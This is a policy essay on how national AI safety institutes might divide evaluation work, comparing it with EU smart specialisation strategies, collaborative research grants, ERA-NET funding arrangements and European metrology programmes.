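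The only known repeat was by Britain's AI Security Institute itself. Anthropic later gave it a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the institute found completed both simulated networks. If a second institute had tested only that version, its report would have seemed to contradict the earlier British report, although both would have been right. Institutes that want to check each other's work therefore need to record exactly which version they tested.

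By June 2026 more governments could use Anthropic's Mythos model, though often through bodies other than their AI safety institutes. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including the Japanese government, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports that Canada's national cyber security centre received access. These bodies mostly wanted to find and fix security flaws in their own systems. They may have learned a good deal about what the model can do, but this work differs from structured testing and would not appear in a count of published evaluations.

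There may have been even less overlap for Mythos 5.1, a successor. Anthropic reportedly did not give it to the British institute before releasing it in September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time this has happened with an Anthropic model. If the report is right, the United States was probably the only government that could have tested the model before release.

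The true amount of overlap is probably larger than the published amount. Britain's institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by late 2025, according to hey.paris, and the American centre has run dozens of evaluations. Both have agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the American ones in 2024. The two institutes must have tested many of the same models, but outsiders cannot count them or compare the tests. The public evidence does not justify assuming either that the institutes waste much of their effort on duplication or that most important results have had a second check.

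Newer programmes may increase the overlap. Tech Jack Solutions' *Japan Revises AI Basic Plan Six Months In* (2026) reports that a draft Japanese plan from June 2026 was expected to make Japan's institute responsible for testing the hacking skills of advanced models, though this is a trade website's reading of a draft and the final duties may differ. Japan would join Britain, the United States and the EU in this work. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) summarises the institute's existing agreement with Anthropic, and the summary covers exchanging information about evaluation methods, which is a weaker tie than early access to models. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists impersonation and fraud among the institute's concerns, and Kenya and Singapore have worked on the same risks.

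When a model's hacking skills alarm the world, every government wants its own institute to study hacking. Each decision is sensible on its own, but together they can leave four institutes studying one danger and none studying another. Only some kind of agreement among the institutes would prevent that.

### Proposals for a different division

*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggested that countries might divide evaluation by geography or by theme. A geographical division would presumably have each institute cover the languages and uses of its own region, much as the members did when they judged answers in February 2025. A thematic one would give each institute a kind of risk or work. According to the post, either should streamline testing, but institutes differ in their legal powers. The EU's office, for example, has a legal right to extensive access to models,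 which many of its partners lack. A division that ignores this could assign a subject to an institute that can't get access to the models it needs.

The Future Society, a non-profit, favours dividing the work by theme. In *Safer together*, it imagines some institutes working on incident response and others on technical evaluations, with each relying on what the others share. This would reduce competition for scarce experts and equipment. But the article warns that "overreliance" on partners in critical areas of safety could be very damaging, because a change of government or a diplomatic dispute could end the cooperation.

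That warning limits the proposal more than it might seem to. The White House's request to keep new models from British testers was a political shift of this kind, and it came less than two years after the Network's first meeting. Governments would surely call hacking and biological weapons critical, and those subjects also need the most specialised staff and secret knowledge. Relying on a partner may therefore be riskiest in the areas where it would save institutes the most. The Future Society's own example avoids part of this problem by dividing research by kind of work rather than kind of danger, but an institute that handles incidents still needs to understand the models that cause them.

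Which work should the institutes do together in the first place? Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offer three criteria:

1. The topic should be urgent and important for AI safety, particularly for decisions that governments face soon.
2. It should suit the institutes' abilities, which are more technical and more focused on safety than those of most government bodies.
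3. Joint work should produce more than the institutes could achieve separately.

An agreed definition of an "AI incident" meets all three criteria, because a definition that only one country uses does little to help compare incidents. A test of one chatbot might meet the first two but not the third. Adan, Guest and Araujo think that standards, information sharing and evaluation meet the criteria particularly well. Their criteria sort topics into joint and separate work but don't determine which institute should take which topic, so a planner would still need to know the opportunity costs.

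The commentary also argues for sharing some test results, which would reduce duplication and keep institutes informed even if only a few of them could test a model. But companies might be less willing to volunteer their models if they knew the results would be shared more widely. This is a problem for any division based on access. Britain's partners benefit from its access only if it shares its findings, but sharing too freely may reduce that access. As a partial solution, the commentary proposes sharing methods for national security tests only among members that already exchange intelligence. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States do so through the Five Eyes alliance, but Kenya and Singapore, which did much of the work in the joint tests, do not belong to it.

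### Smaller countries and a British broker

Australia announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding and a planned start in early 2026. Hey.paris welcomed the decision but doubted that a "willingness to participate" would be enough to offer partners. It urged Australia to specialise, and suggested particular kinds of risk, how people use AI in Australia, or evaluation methods for smaller countries that import their AI. An institute that specialised in Australian use could check how government systems handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules. However, the new institute's job advertisements covered weapons, hacking, loss of control, influence campaigns and wider social risks, which is nearly everything such an institute might study.

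The joint tests suggest that carefully repeating other people's tests could be a fourth speciality. Australia was the only member to run models in both 2025 exercises without leading either, and it did so before it had an institute, using researchers from bodies such as Data61, part of the national science agency. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the arrangement for the February tests. This work requires staff who can run models well, but they don't need to invent every test, and a partner with a reputation for honest checking would be useful whatever the subject. The programme would be hard to justify to a minister, since a good check usually leaves the original finding unchanged.

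Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks most countries should stop trying to influence how advanced models are developed. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he addresses safety advocates in "middle powers", by which he means countries other than the United States and China. He argues that these countries can do little to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that attempts to do so have made American politicians more hostile to safety work. Such attempts also use up limited talent and political goodwill that could go to work at home.

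Leicht wants that effort to go into how AI is used, how well a country can withstand its misuse, and how its economy copes if income moves to foreign AI companies. He thinks misuse may cause severe harm early in middle powers, whose people are rich enough to attract criminals and whose governments focus less on AI. An institute that took his advice would spend less time on whether a new American model is safe to release and more on whether a hospital could withstand an attack by someone using it.

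The second question depends on something like the first. A hospital can't know how urgently to improve its defences until somebody has found out what the latest models can do. The British test of Mythos Preview served both purposes, and ended with advice on security updates, access controls and keeping logs. Leicht could fairly reply that every other country can read that advice for free, so ten institutes don't need to repeat the test. That holds as long as someone reliable keeps testing and publishing. If every member except the United States turned to resilience, the world would depend on an American centre that has stopped publishing its research.

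Chatham House, a London think tank, agrees that middle powers are unlikely to produce the next great advance in AI hacking, but concludes that they should act together. The Network could share information about threats and support teams that respond to attacks across borders, though Chatham House concedes that the Network's members did not design it for political action. The British government has moved some way in this direction. After the Mythos test, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

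Britain's speciality has so far depended on early access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that the institute needs a less fragile basis for its work, since it lost that access for 17 days in the autumn. They propose that it act as an "honest broker" on difficult technical subjects. It has the staff for this, and it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. The main subjects they suggest are verification, meaning ways to check claims and commitments about AI, and methods for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. They also want the institute to avoid spreading its experts too thinly, and advise it against becoming a research funder or leading the government's adoption of AI.

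Cavanaugh and Camilleri would also like the institute to help British testing companies become trusted suppliers and win contracts, which they admit would need a political decision to widen its remit. This part of their plan fits badly with the role of broker. France or Singapore might reasonably wonder whether the institute was recommending a method because it worked or because British firms sold it. Britain's closeness to the American companies could raise similar doubts in Beijing.

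The case for the research itself is stronger. The institute could use open-weight models and ordinary computers to develop much of the technology for verification and for tracing agents, so the work could continue if Washington or a developer cut off access again. The other members could also use the results without asking for the same access.

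## What does Europe's smart specialisation policy show about choosing specialities?

Proposals like these mostly leave each government to judge what its institute is good at. The European Union has asked its regions to make a similar judgement, with far more money at stake. Under **smart specialisation**, each region chooses a few research priorities that build on its strengths and directs EU funds towards them. Regions wrote strategies for this in the EU's 2014–20 budget period, and several groups of economists have since checked whether the strategies matched the regions' capabilities.

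### The original idea

The policy began with a group of economists who advised the EU's research commissioner. *Smart Specialisation* (Foray, David and Hall, 2009) is mainly about regions that lead in no major field of science or technology. Such a region might spread its money thinly across biotechnology, information technology and nanotechnology, and make no real impact in any of them. The three economists wanted it to invest in research that would complement its existing industries.

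Smart specialisation's proponents pictured a division of labour between regions. Leading regions would invent general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy, and other regions would work out how to apply them at home. A wine region, for instance, could use nanotechnology to check the quality of its wine. Their fullest example was Finland's paper industry, where some firms were increasing their research spending to find uses for nanotechnology. A region that applies technologies in this way competes with others of roughly its own strength, so the leaders are less likely to push it out.

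The AI safety institutes already do something similar. Kenyan staff, for example, wrote fraud tasks for Singapore's testing platform. A winemaker can depend on nanotechnology developed elsewhere without harm, because it has no need to control how that technology develops, but depending on Singapore's platform leaves Kenya with less control over its own tests.

Foray and colleagues proposed that regions find their specialities through **entrepreneurial discovery**, in which local firms, universities and laboratories try out possibilities and learn which ones work. They did not want officials to choose the specialities, and they ruled out both a grand plan and a forecasting exercise ordered from a consulting firm. People usually have to be in a region to find out whether a new product suits its skills, materials and buyers, because nobody has written this down.

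Firms earn little from discovering a new speciality. A firm that spends two years learning that nanotechnology suits olive oil will soon have imitators, and a patent won't keep them out of the field. Each firm therefore has a reason to let another go first. Foray and colleagues wanted governments to subsidise the search, support training in the skills that proved necessary, and evaluate the results so that support ended neither too early nor too late. They warned that people who benefited from a programme, or rivals who wanted it closed, might capture the evaluation.

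### A condition of funding

From 2014, regions had to submit a smart specialisation strategy to qualify for money from the EU's development funds. Deegan, Broekel and Fitjar (2021), in *Searching through the Haystack*, cite a count of more than 120 strategies in about five years, with more than €67 billion available to support them. The European Commission set up a platform in Seville to advise the regions, but most of the research on how to pick priorities did not exist yet. Most regions relied on focus groups and lists of their strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats, and very few used formal tools. Foray, David and Hall (2011), who came up with the idea of smart specialisation, had already written of a growing gap between the policy and the theory behind it.

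The funding rule also gave regions a reason not to choose. *Evaluating the Implementation of Smart Specialization Policy* (Marrocu, Paci and colleagues, 2022) explains that each region had to spend a significant part of its EU regional development money on the sectors in its strategy. A government that left out a sector denied firms in that sector the chance of a grant, but it gave up very little by adding one. Politicians therefore had an incentive to define the priorities as broadly as the Commission would allow.

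### How close is a new field to an old strength?

Despite its name, smart specialisation aims for diversification. A region is supposed to use its existing strengths to enter new fields, but Deegan and colleagues report that the word "specialisation" led some officials to think they should just reinforce the industries they had. Balassa's index can show where a region already has an advantage, but to judge a strategy we also need to know how close the new fields are to the old ones.

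Balland, Boschma and colleagues (2018), in *Smart specialization policy in the European Union*, measure this closeness with patents. Patent offices sort inventions into classes, and one patent can belong to several. If two classes often appear on the same patent, the two technologies probably draw on similar knowledge. The **relatedness density** of technology $i$ in region $r$ is:

$$D_{r,i} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} \phi_{ij}\,A_{r,j}}{\sum_{j \neq i} \phi_{ij}}$$

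Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the relatedness of technologies $i$ and $j$, and $A_{r,j}$ is 1 if the region has an advantage in technology $j$ and 0 if it does not. A region has an advantage in a technology that makes up a larger share of the region's patents than of the EU's. A density of 100 means that the region has an advantage in every technology related to the new one, and a density of 0 means that it has an advantage in none of them.

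Suppose a wine region is considering two new technologies: delivery drones and sensors that check wine. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only four other technologies exist. The figures are invented.

| Other technology | Does the region have an advantage? | Relatedness to wine sensors | Relatedness to delivery drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food chemistry | Yes | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Optical instruments | Yes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
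| Microchips | No | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Engines | No | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For the sensors, the region has an advantage in technologies worth 0.7 out of a total of 1.0, so the density is 70. For the drones it is 20. The region would probably find sensors much easier to develop. (The measure is crude in some ways. It treats a slight advantage the same as an enormous one, and it misses any skill that people don't patent.)

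Balland and colleagues calculated these densities for 282 European regions and 617 technologies, using patents from 1985 to 2009. When a technology's density was 10% higher, the region was 23–26% more likely to gain an advantage in it in the following five-year period.

Density indicates how hard it will be for a region to enter a new field, but an easy field may not be worth entering. Balland and colleagues use complexity to estimate the benefit. A technology is complex if few regions can produce it and those regions tend to have many other skills, which makes it hard to copy and therefore profitable. The researchers call choosing technologies that are both complex and close to existing strengths the "high road". Choosing complex but distant ones is a "casino" policy, which might pay well but will probably fail.

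### Long lists and popular choices

Few regions wrote short lists. Di Cataldo, Monastiriotis and Rodríguez-Pose examined 244 regional and national strategies in *How ‘Smart’ Are Smart Specialization Strategies?*. Most listed 18 economic sectors or fewer, but Calabria in southern Italy listed 48, and Navarra in Spain named 88 scientific fields. Many of the choices were also the same across Europe. Information services appeared in 69% of the strategies. Medical sciences appeared in 64%, a share that Di Cataldo and colleagues call implausible.

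A long list can still make sense, as Di Cataldo and colleagues accept, because a single goal may involve many sectors. They also found some logic in the overall pattern. The strategies fell into five groups, and the group that favoured culture and leisure consisted mainly of tourist areas. But a region that lists half its economy has not narrowed its choices much. The researchers suspect that some governments were offering "something for everybody", since every listed sector could receive EU money.

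They also concluded that regions copied their neighbours. For every two extra headings in the neighbours' strategies, a region tended to have about one extra in its own. This relationship was significant for regions that scored lower on an index of regional government quality, but not for those that scored higher. The evidence for copying is indirect because it is based on how many headings each strategy had, not which ones. Deegan and colleagues compared the sectors that 128 regions chose. A neighbour's choice of a sector made no significant difference to whether a region chose it too, but a choice by another region in the same country raised the odds by about 4%. That could be imitation, but it could also be due to advice from the national government, or to regions with similar economies choosing similar sectors.

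A region that lists only a few priorities may still support a broad range of activities. In *Smart Specialisation from Concept to Practice*, an assessment for the Commission's research centre, Gianelle, Guzzo and Mieszkowski (2019) examined regions' listed priorities, how they selected projects and what kinds of support they offered. They found that regions and countries tended to get round the requirement to be selective by defining their priorities broadly and tying their spending to them only loosely. Di Cataldo and colleagues summarise later work by Gianelle and others on 39 Italian and Polish regions, which found that the priorities of at least 11 failed to meet the policy's own criteria.

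Gianelle and colleagues suggest that so many governments did this because of lobbying, the political rewards of spreading money widely, fear of backing the wrong sector, and a lack of capable staff. They add that the EU's incentives did not fully support selection. These are hypotheses, but they fit the funding rule well, because a region that chose three sectors would have offended firms in all the others and received no extra money.

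### Did regions choose what they were good at?

Marrocu and colleagues compared the sectors that 166 regions chose with the regions' employment in 64 sectors. On average, a region had an advantage in 43% of the sectors it chose. For 107 regions, they found no statistically significant link between the sectors the region chose and those where it had an advantage.

That 43% should be compared with chance, because a region that chose sectors at random would also choose some in which it had an advantage. Based on the study's other figures, a typical region appears to have had an advantage in roughly a third of all sectors. The regions therefore seem to have done only a little better than chance.

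Used alone, this test is also harsh, because the policy encouraged regions to enter new fields. Marrocu and colleagues also calculated relatedness density, using employment instead of patents. They treated two sectors as related if regions with an advantage in one tended to have an advantage in the other. On their scale from 0 to 1, the average density was 0.354 for the chosen sectors and 0.345 for all sectors, so the chosen sectors were, on average, about as close to regions' strengths as sectors in general.

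They then measured how far each region fell short of its best possible list. For a region that had chosen ten sectors, they compared the average density of those ten with the average of the ten closest sectors available to it. Mazowieckie, the region around Warsaw, fell short by only 1.6%, while Bulgaria, which wrote one strategy for the whole country, fell short by 35%. The gap was above 10% in 92 regions. Only 15 regions did well on both tests, and they included parts of Spain, Greece and Austria, so a region did not have to be wealthy to do well.

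Deegan and colleagues reached a somewhat more favourable conclusion. In the 128 regions they studied, a one-unit rise in a sector's relatedness increased the odds that the region would choose it by 2–8%. A one-unit rise in complexity, which they measured by the skills that jobs in the sector demand, increased the odds by 1–2%. Regions tended to choose sectors that suited them and sectors that were hard to enter, but they did not especially look for sectors with both qualities. Their priorities included impressive sectors that they could not realistically enter and accessible sectors of little value.

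The two studies may differ in their findings partly because they cover different regions. Marrocu and colleagues found that southern regions stayed closest to their strengths and eastern regions strayed furthest. They note that the sample used by Deegan and colleagues includes all the southern countries but, from the east, mainly Romania. That sample also includes Polish regions, so location is at best part of the explanation. Both studies relied on the same Commission database of priorities, so they are not fully independent checks on each other.

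Both Marrocu and colleagues and Di Cataldo and colleagues found that the quality of government mattered, using an index that covers corruption, impartiality and public services. Regions with better government wrote more focused strategies that stayed closer to their strengths. A region's level of education made no clear difference. Marrocu and colleagues suspect that weaker governments give in more easily to local firms and have more trouble gathering the facts they need. But well-governed regions also tend to be rich, and the correlation is so close that the data can't separate the two effects very well.

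### Did a good match lead to growth?

In *Do EU regions benefit from Smart Specialisation principles?*, Rigby, Roesler and colleagues (2022) used patents to see which technologies 145 European cities gained or lost an advantage in between 1981 and 2015. A city scored well on their index if the technologies it gained were complex and close to its other strengths, and the ones it lost were simple and distant. They then compared changes in the scores with economic growth, allowing for factors such as population density and the share of jobs in manufacturing.

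A one-unit rise in the index was associated with about 4.1% of extra GDP growth over five years. When Rigby and colleagues separated the two parts of the index, complexity was clearly linked to growth but relatedness was not. Relatedness became significant only in a second model, designed to remove the influence of growth on technology by using data on the cities' locations. The results for jobs were weaker, and in the second model the index had no significant link with employment.

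These results don't test the policy, because regions began to adopt it in 2014 and nearly all the data come from before then. Growth may also raise a city's score by attracting engineers who work on complex technologies. The second model was meant to deal with that, but Rigby and colleagues still call for a much more careful causal study. They also left out cities with few patents, the kind of place that Foray, David and Hall had most in mind.

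A less obvious problem is that the index counts only the advantages a city gained. A city that spent ten years trying and failing to break into microchips would lose no points. The index therefore partly measures success, and successful cities would be expected to grow faster anyway.

A controlled comparison would have avoided most of this. Suppose the EU had drawn lots, told half of its regions to fund only fields close to their strengths, and let the other half fund whatever they liked. A later difference in growth between the two halves would be good evidence about the rule. But every region that wanted the money had to write a strategy, so there was no natural group to compare them with. Marrocu and colleagues expected timing to cause further trouble, because regions had until 2023 to spend the money and the pandemic hit their economies in between. (Crescenzi, de Blasio and Giua did evaluate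 a forerunner of the policy in southern Italy, with discouraging results.)

The finding that regions usually move into related fields is similarly limited, because a grant achieves nothing if the region would have entered the field anyway. Deegan and colleagues raise this worry about regions that choose related but simple sectors. An official can infer from a high density that a project will probably succeed, but not that it needs public money.

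### Is the theory wrong, or the practice?

Critics have attacked both the idea of smart specialisation and the way regions used it. In *Six critical questions about smart specialization*, Hassink and Gong (2019) call the concept confusing because it actually means diversification. They think it relies too heavily on a conventional model of innovation led by science and technology, and they doubt that it is a new policy instrument. They also expect weak regions to benefit less and want more rigorous measurement. Their most serious criticism is that entrepreneurial discovery may lead to lock-in. The people who identify opportunities already work in the region's existing industries, so they may favour more support for those industries.

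In *In response to 'Six critical questions about smart spezialisation'*, Foray (2019) restated the principles that had not changed and set out the lessons learned since 2014. Benner complained in *Six additional questions about smart specialization* that the policy paid too much attention to brands and documents and too little to the process of choosing. Foray gave a sharper defence in *Six additional replies*, arguing that academics had improved the concept considerably, while regions were still largely following the Commission's original instructions. Critics should therefore make clear whether they object to the theory or to its implementation.

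That is fair about the long lists. Smart specialisation wasn't meant to produce lists like Navarra's, which named 88 scientific fields. But the theory requires governments to leave most of their industries off a list that brings in money, and many predictably wouldn't. A theory of how to choose priorities is incomplete if it doesn't explain why a government would want to choose. The 2009 paper covered the incentives of entrepreneurs in much more depth than those of ministers.

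The charge of lock-in is aimed at the theory, and the evidence on it is mixed. Relatedness density does favour whatever lies next to a region's present strengths. Rigby and colleagues reply that such steps can add up to a large change over time, as each new skill brings others within reach. They also cite a study in which regions that moved into related fields coped better with shocks. Hassink and Gong's worry about weak regions is harder to dismiss, because a region with few strengths has few fields close to them. In the figures that Marrocu and colleagues calculated, average density ranged from 0.14 in north-eastern Romania to 0.61 in Hungary. (Hungary counted as one region, which flatters its figure, since a whole country has more industries to build on.)

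### What carries over to AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes almost certainly face the same pull towards long lists, as the job advertisements for Australia's new institute suggest. A minister who leaves a danger off the list will get the blame if it causes harm, and little credit for trusting a partner to cover it. If the Network ever offered money or access to institutes that declared a speciality, it should expect them to declare several. It would learn more by asking each institute which work it will stop doing, because giving up a subject means moving staff, while adding one to a list of strengths requires no change.

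Fashion is likely to influence the institutes' choices too. Hacking is an obvious priority for an institute after Claude Mythos, just as information services were for a European region in 2014. Deegan and colleagues found signs that regions had considered each sector separately, without asking how their priorities fitted together. The Network's ten institutes could easily choose their priorities without asking how they fit together across the Network, unless someone compares all ten plans before governments approve them.

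Regions were also poor at judging their own strengths, or at least at acting on what they knew. Marrocu and colleagues used ordinary employment statistics to check the regions' choices, but only years after those choices were made. A similar check on institutes should happen before they choose specialities, and it can't rely on statistics. Economists estimated relatedness by comparing hundreds of regions, but estimates from ten institutes and a handful of joint tests would be mostly noise. A trial in which several institutes do the same tasks would be a better guide.

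Foray, David and Hall's warning about capture applies to whoever judges that trial. Few people outside the institutes and the AI companies are qualified to assess a test for biological weapons. A partner institute may want the same speciality, and a company may prefer a lenient tester. To reduce this risk, a third party could plant known weaknesses in an open-weight model and count how many each institute finds. The count would not measure everything that makes a good tester, but institutes and companies would find it hard to influence through lobbying.

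Other lessons do not transfer to AI safety institutes, because institutes supply knowledge that everyone can use, whereas regions sell products. Information services appear in 69% of strategies, so many regions are presumably subsidising firms to compete for the same customers. Institutes that choose the same subject may be checking each other's work, so a subject's popularity alone is weaker evidence of a mistake among institutes than among regions.

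Balland and colleagues value complex technologies because other regions can't easily copy them, which keeps the profits in the region. An evaluation that only one AI safety institute can run may likewise bring it prestige, but its partners can't check the result, and the work stops if the institute loses its staff. A government that used the "high road" to choose its institute's specialities would be rewarding the institute for being hard to replace.

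Finally, the regions had no duty to cover every sector between them, since Europeans could import goods, such as textiles, that no region chose. But if no AI safety institute chose to study biological weapons, governments might have little evidence beyond the developers' own tests.

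## What do evaluations of joint research programmes show?

European regions wrote their strategies mostly alone, but institutes that divide up research have to keep agreeing who does what, passing on results and combining their work. The time this takes is a **coordination cost**, which the example of institutes A and B left out. By specialising, A and B completed 90 cyber evaluations instead of 60, along with the same 45 language evaluations. If coordination used up a sixth of both institutes' time, they would be back to 60 cyber evaluations, the same number as if they had split their teams evenly.

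### Paying firms to work together

The strongest causal evidence comes from southern Italy. *Cohesion Policy incentives for collaborative industrial research* (Crescenzi, de Blasio and Giua, 2018) evaluated a programme that put about €1 billion into industrial research in Calabria, Campania, Apulia and Sicily. The programme was a precursor to smart specialisation, limiting grants to nine fields, such as aerospace and biotechnology. Firms had to apply in groups, and groups that included a research centre had a better chance of winning a grant.

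Independent experts scored 533 applications in 2010. The money ran out at a score of 104.4, so 32 projects that had passed the quality threshold received nothing. Grants averaged about €6 million. A project that scored 105 was probably much like one that scored 104, but only the first got a grant. Crescenzi and colleagues therefore compared firms just above the cut-off with firms just below it, where chance almost decided who won, a method called regression discontinuity. Before the grants, the two groups were alike on nearly everything the researchers checked, although the winners earned a lower return on their assets.

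Between 2011 and 2014, the grants made no detectable difference to investment or employment. Value added, the value of a firm's output minus the materials and services it buys, was lower among firms that won grants, though this result was only just statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise because they rest on 105 observations for investment and fewer than 70 for each of the other two outcomes, so a worthwhile gain in investment or employment could have gone undetected.

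The grants had the weakest effects on value added and jobs in consortia with more than 13 partners. The effect on jobs was better in consortia that included a university, but the effects on investment and value added were not. This part of the evidence is weaker because partners were not assigned by anything close to chance. Firms that join a very large consortium may differ from those that don't, and Crescenzi and colleagues suspect that some applicants included a university only to raise their score.

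The researchers conclude that collaboration fails when public incentives induce it, and that single firms should sometimes be able to apply alone. That may be right, but their design can't establish it. Every applicant had to collaborate, so the study compares consortia that received a grant with consortia that didn't, and it can only show the effect of the money. The results also may not apply to AI safety institutes, because they come from the accounts of firms in some of Italy's poorest regions during the four years after a severe recession, and an institute isn't trying to raise its value added.

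The suspicion about universities does apply to the Network. If governments judged the Network by its number of joint projects, its members would have a reason to add each other's names to work that one of them could have done alone.

### Why more partners can mean weaker results

Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded. They compared how the investigators coordinated their work with what each project produced, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Dividing responsibility for tasks and transferring knowledge among the investigators stood out as predictors of good results.

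Cummings and Kiesler found that projects involving more universities tended to produce less. These projects also coordinated less, though they presumably needed to coordinate more. Insufficient coordination accounted for the link between extra universities and weaker results, so a project that coordinated well across several universities was not at an obvious disadvantage.

However, this is a correlation based on investigators' own accounts. People who remember a project fondly may give generous answers about both its meetings and its findings. It's also easier to keep colleagues talking when a project is going well.

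In an earlier study of 62 projects by the same pair, projects that spanned more universities reported fewer good outcomes, while those that spanned more disciplines reported as many as the others, according to the abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*. Bringing the researchers together in person helped only slightly. So a chemist and a programmer in one building may work together more easily than two programmers in London and Singapore. This favours giving each institute a whole piece of work, with a clear handover at the end, over spreading every piece across several institutes.

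The July 2025 hacking tests came close to this, because each institute had its own settings to vary and could finish that task by itself.

In *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science*, Cummings and Kiesler argue that discoveries can require scientists to change their goals, collaborators or tasks midway, which a fixed division of labour makes harder. They describe how accounting rules and legal barriers kept resources at one university when another university in the same project needed them. Governments would find such changes harder still, because moving a classified task to another country also raises security problems.

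The number of relationships in a consortium grows much faster than the number of partners. Ten partners can form 45 pairs, and thirteen can form 78. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) suggests that consortia of about 5 to 10 partners can often still coordinate directly, which puts the Network at the upper limit, but this is a practitioner's judgement with no data behind it. The same essay proposes tracking the ratio of staff who coordinate to staff who do research. An institute could do that with its existing payroll records, and would notice fairly early if meetings were displacing tests.

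Some bureaucracy seems to help large research collaborations. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) summarises work by Shrum, Genuth and Chompalov on large groups in particle physics, space science, oceanography and geophysics. A degree of formal management made these groups more likely to succeed, even those with no hierarchy. The scientists valued rules that protected their right to collect and use data and stopped any one institution from imposing its interests on the rest. A similar rule letting Kenya rerun the tests it helped to write would place very little burden on the Network.

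Joint work may also produce less independent thought than the number of participants suggests. *International Research Collaboration* (2018) tested the hypothesis that international teams would combine ideas more creatively, but its results did not support it. One possible explanation it gives is that participants keep their disagreements to themselves and defer to a lead author. If this happens in the Network, a report with nine institutes' names on it may contain only one institute's judgement, but nobody has measured whether it does.

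### Who pays for whose researchers?

European governments have tried for two decades to align the research they fund at home. The main instrument was the ERA-NET, a network of national funding agencies that jointly invites proposals from international teams. Joint Programming Initiatives do something similar for broad problems such as dementia, and aim to bring national strategies closer together. By the end of 2024, such partnerships had launched more than 900 joint calls for proposals and funded more than 11,000 projects, according to ERA-LEARN's *Annual Report 2024*. (ERA-LEARN is a support service for these partnerships.)

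The agencies usually choose projects together, but each country funds only its own researchers. The alternative is a **common pot**, which funds the best projects wherever the researchers are. The choice of funding method can change which research gets done.

Suppose country A sets aside €1 million for a joint call, while B and C set aside €4 million each. Every good project has one team in each country, and each team costs €0.5 million. Experts rank the projects from best to worst.

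| Arrangement | Projects funded | Money left over |
|---|---|---|
| Each country pays only for its own teams | 2 | €6 million |
| The same, with €1 million of EU money for countries that run out | 4 | €4 million |
| One common pot of €9 million | 6 | None |

Under the first arrangement, A can afford only two teams. B and C still have money, but they can't fund the third-best project without A, so they can either leave the money unspent or fund a weaker project that has no team in A. Applicants who expect this have a reason to choose partners from countries with money left, even if others would do the work better, and this is close to the opposite of dividing research by comparative advantage.

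The common pot funds three times as many projects, but B and C each pay in €4 million and their researchers receive €3 million, while A pays in €1 million and its researchers also receive €3 million. Ministers in B and C would have to defend the shortfall at home, which is probably why the separate arrangement has survived.

ERA-LEARN (2015) warned networks that one agency could run out of money and leave the others unable to follow the common ranking. Networks tried limiting how many projects each researcher could join, inviting fewer full proposals, and asking governments for more money once they had seen the applications. Two-thirds of the networks that replied to ERA-LEARN also kept part of their EU top-up in a "balancing" pot, as in the second row of the table. The top-up could be at most a third of the total.

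More central money seems to have made the calls for proposals bigger and the selection stricter. *The ERA-NET scheme from FP6 to Horizon 2020* reports that budgets averaged €19 million per call under ERA-NET Plus, which added EU money to national funds, compared with €7 million for ordinary ERA-NETs. More countries took part, and they could choose projects purely on quality. These figures don't measure whether the research was any better.

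The same review found that networks continuing from an earlier EU programme drew in more than 16 euros for each euro of EU support, compared with 7 for new networks. It treats this as evidence that continuity matters. That may well be true, but networks that worked badly had probably already closed, so the continuing ones would have looked better even if continuity made no difference.

There is less evidence that governments changed what they fund at home. Their agencies have formed lasting links and learned from one another, but national strategies do not seem to have become much more alike. The best evidence that governments value the joint calls is that they keep paying for them, since saying in a questionnaire that they want more costs nothing. In 2024 they committed more than €205 million to calls by partnerships from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–20, and 68% of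 this was for additional calls, which get no EU top-up.

The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2024) covers the whole programme, which spent nearly €80 billion on more than 35,000 projects. Its best-known figure, repeated in *Horizon 2020 evaluation shows that investment in EU research and innovation greatly pays off*, is a forecast that each euro of cost will bring Europeans five euros of benefit by 2040. The forecast doesn't compare this return with what governments would have gained by spending the same money separately, which is the comparison that matters for dividing research.

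### Europe's measurement institutes

National metrology institutes, such as NIST in the United States, are much older than the AI safety institutes but are their closest parallel. Metrology is the science of measurement, and these institutes maintain a country's reference measurements, for example of mass, time or radiation doses, so that laboratories and firms can check their own instruments. Like the AI safety institutes, they are public bodies of very unequal size, their research feeds into standards, and people in other countries have to be able to trust their results.

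According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on an early joint programme, Europe's national metrology institutes had to cover new fields such as biotechnology and nanotechnology around 2000, while long-standing users wanted greater precision and public funding was static. AI safety institutes would recognise this problem. The metrology institutes responded by doing part of their research together. The European Metrology Programme for Innovation and Research (EMPIR) succeeded the European Metrology Research Programme (EMRP) in 2014, and the European Partnership on Metrology followed in 2021. EURAMET, the institutes' association, runs these programmes.

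The sums are large by the standards of AI safety institutes. Twenty-three countries contributed €219 million to the EMRP, according to EURAMET's *Impact of the EMRP*. The EU and national governments each put €300 million into EMPIR. For the current partnership, the EU has promised €300 million and national governments have promised €389 million.

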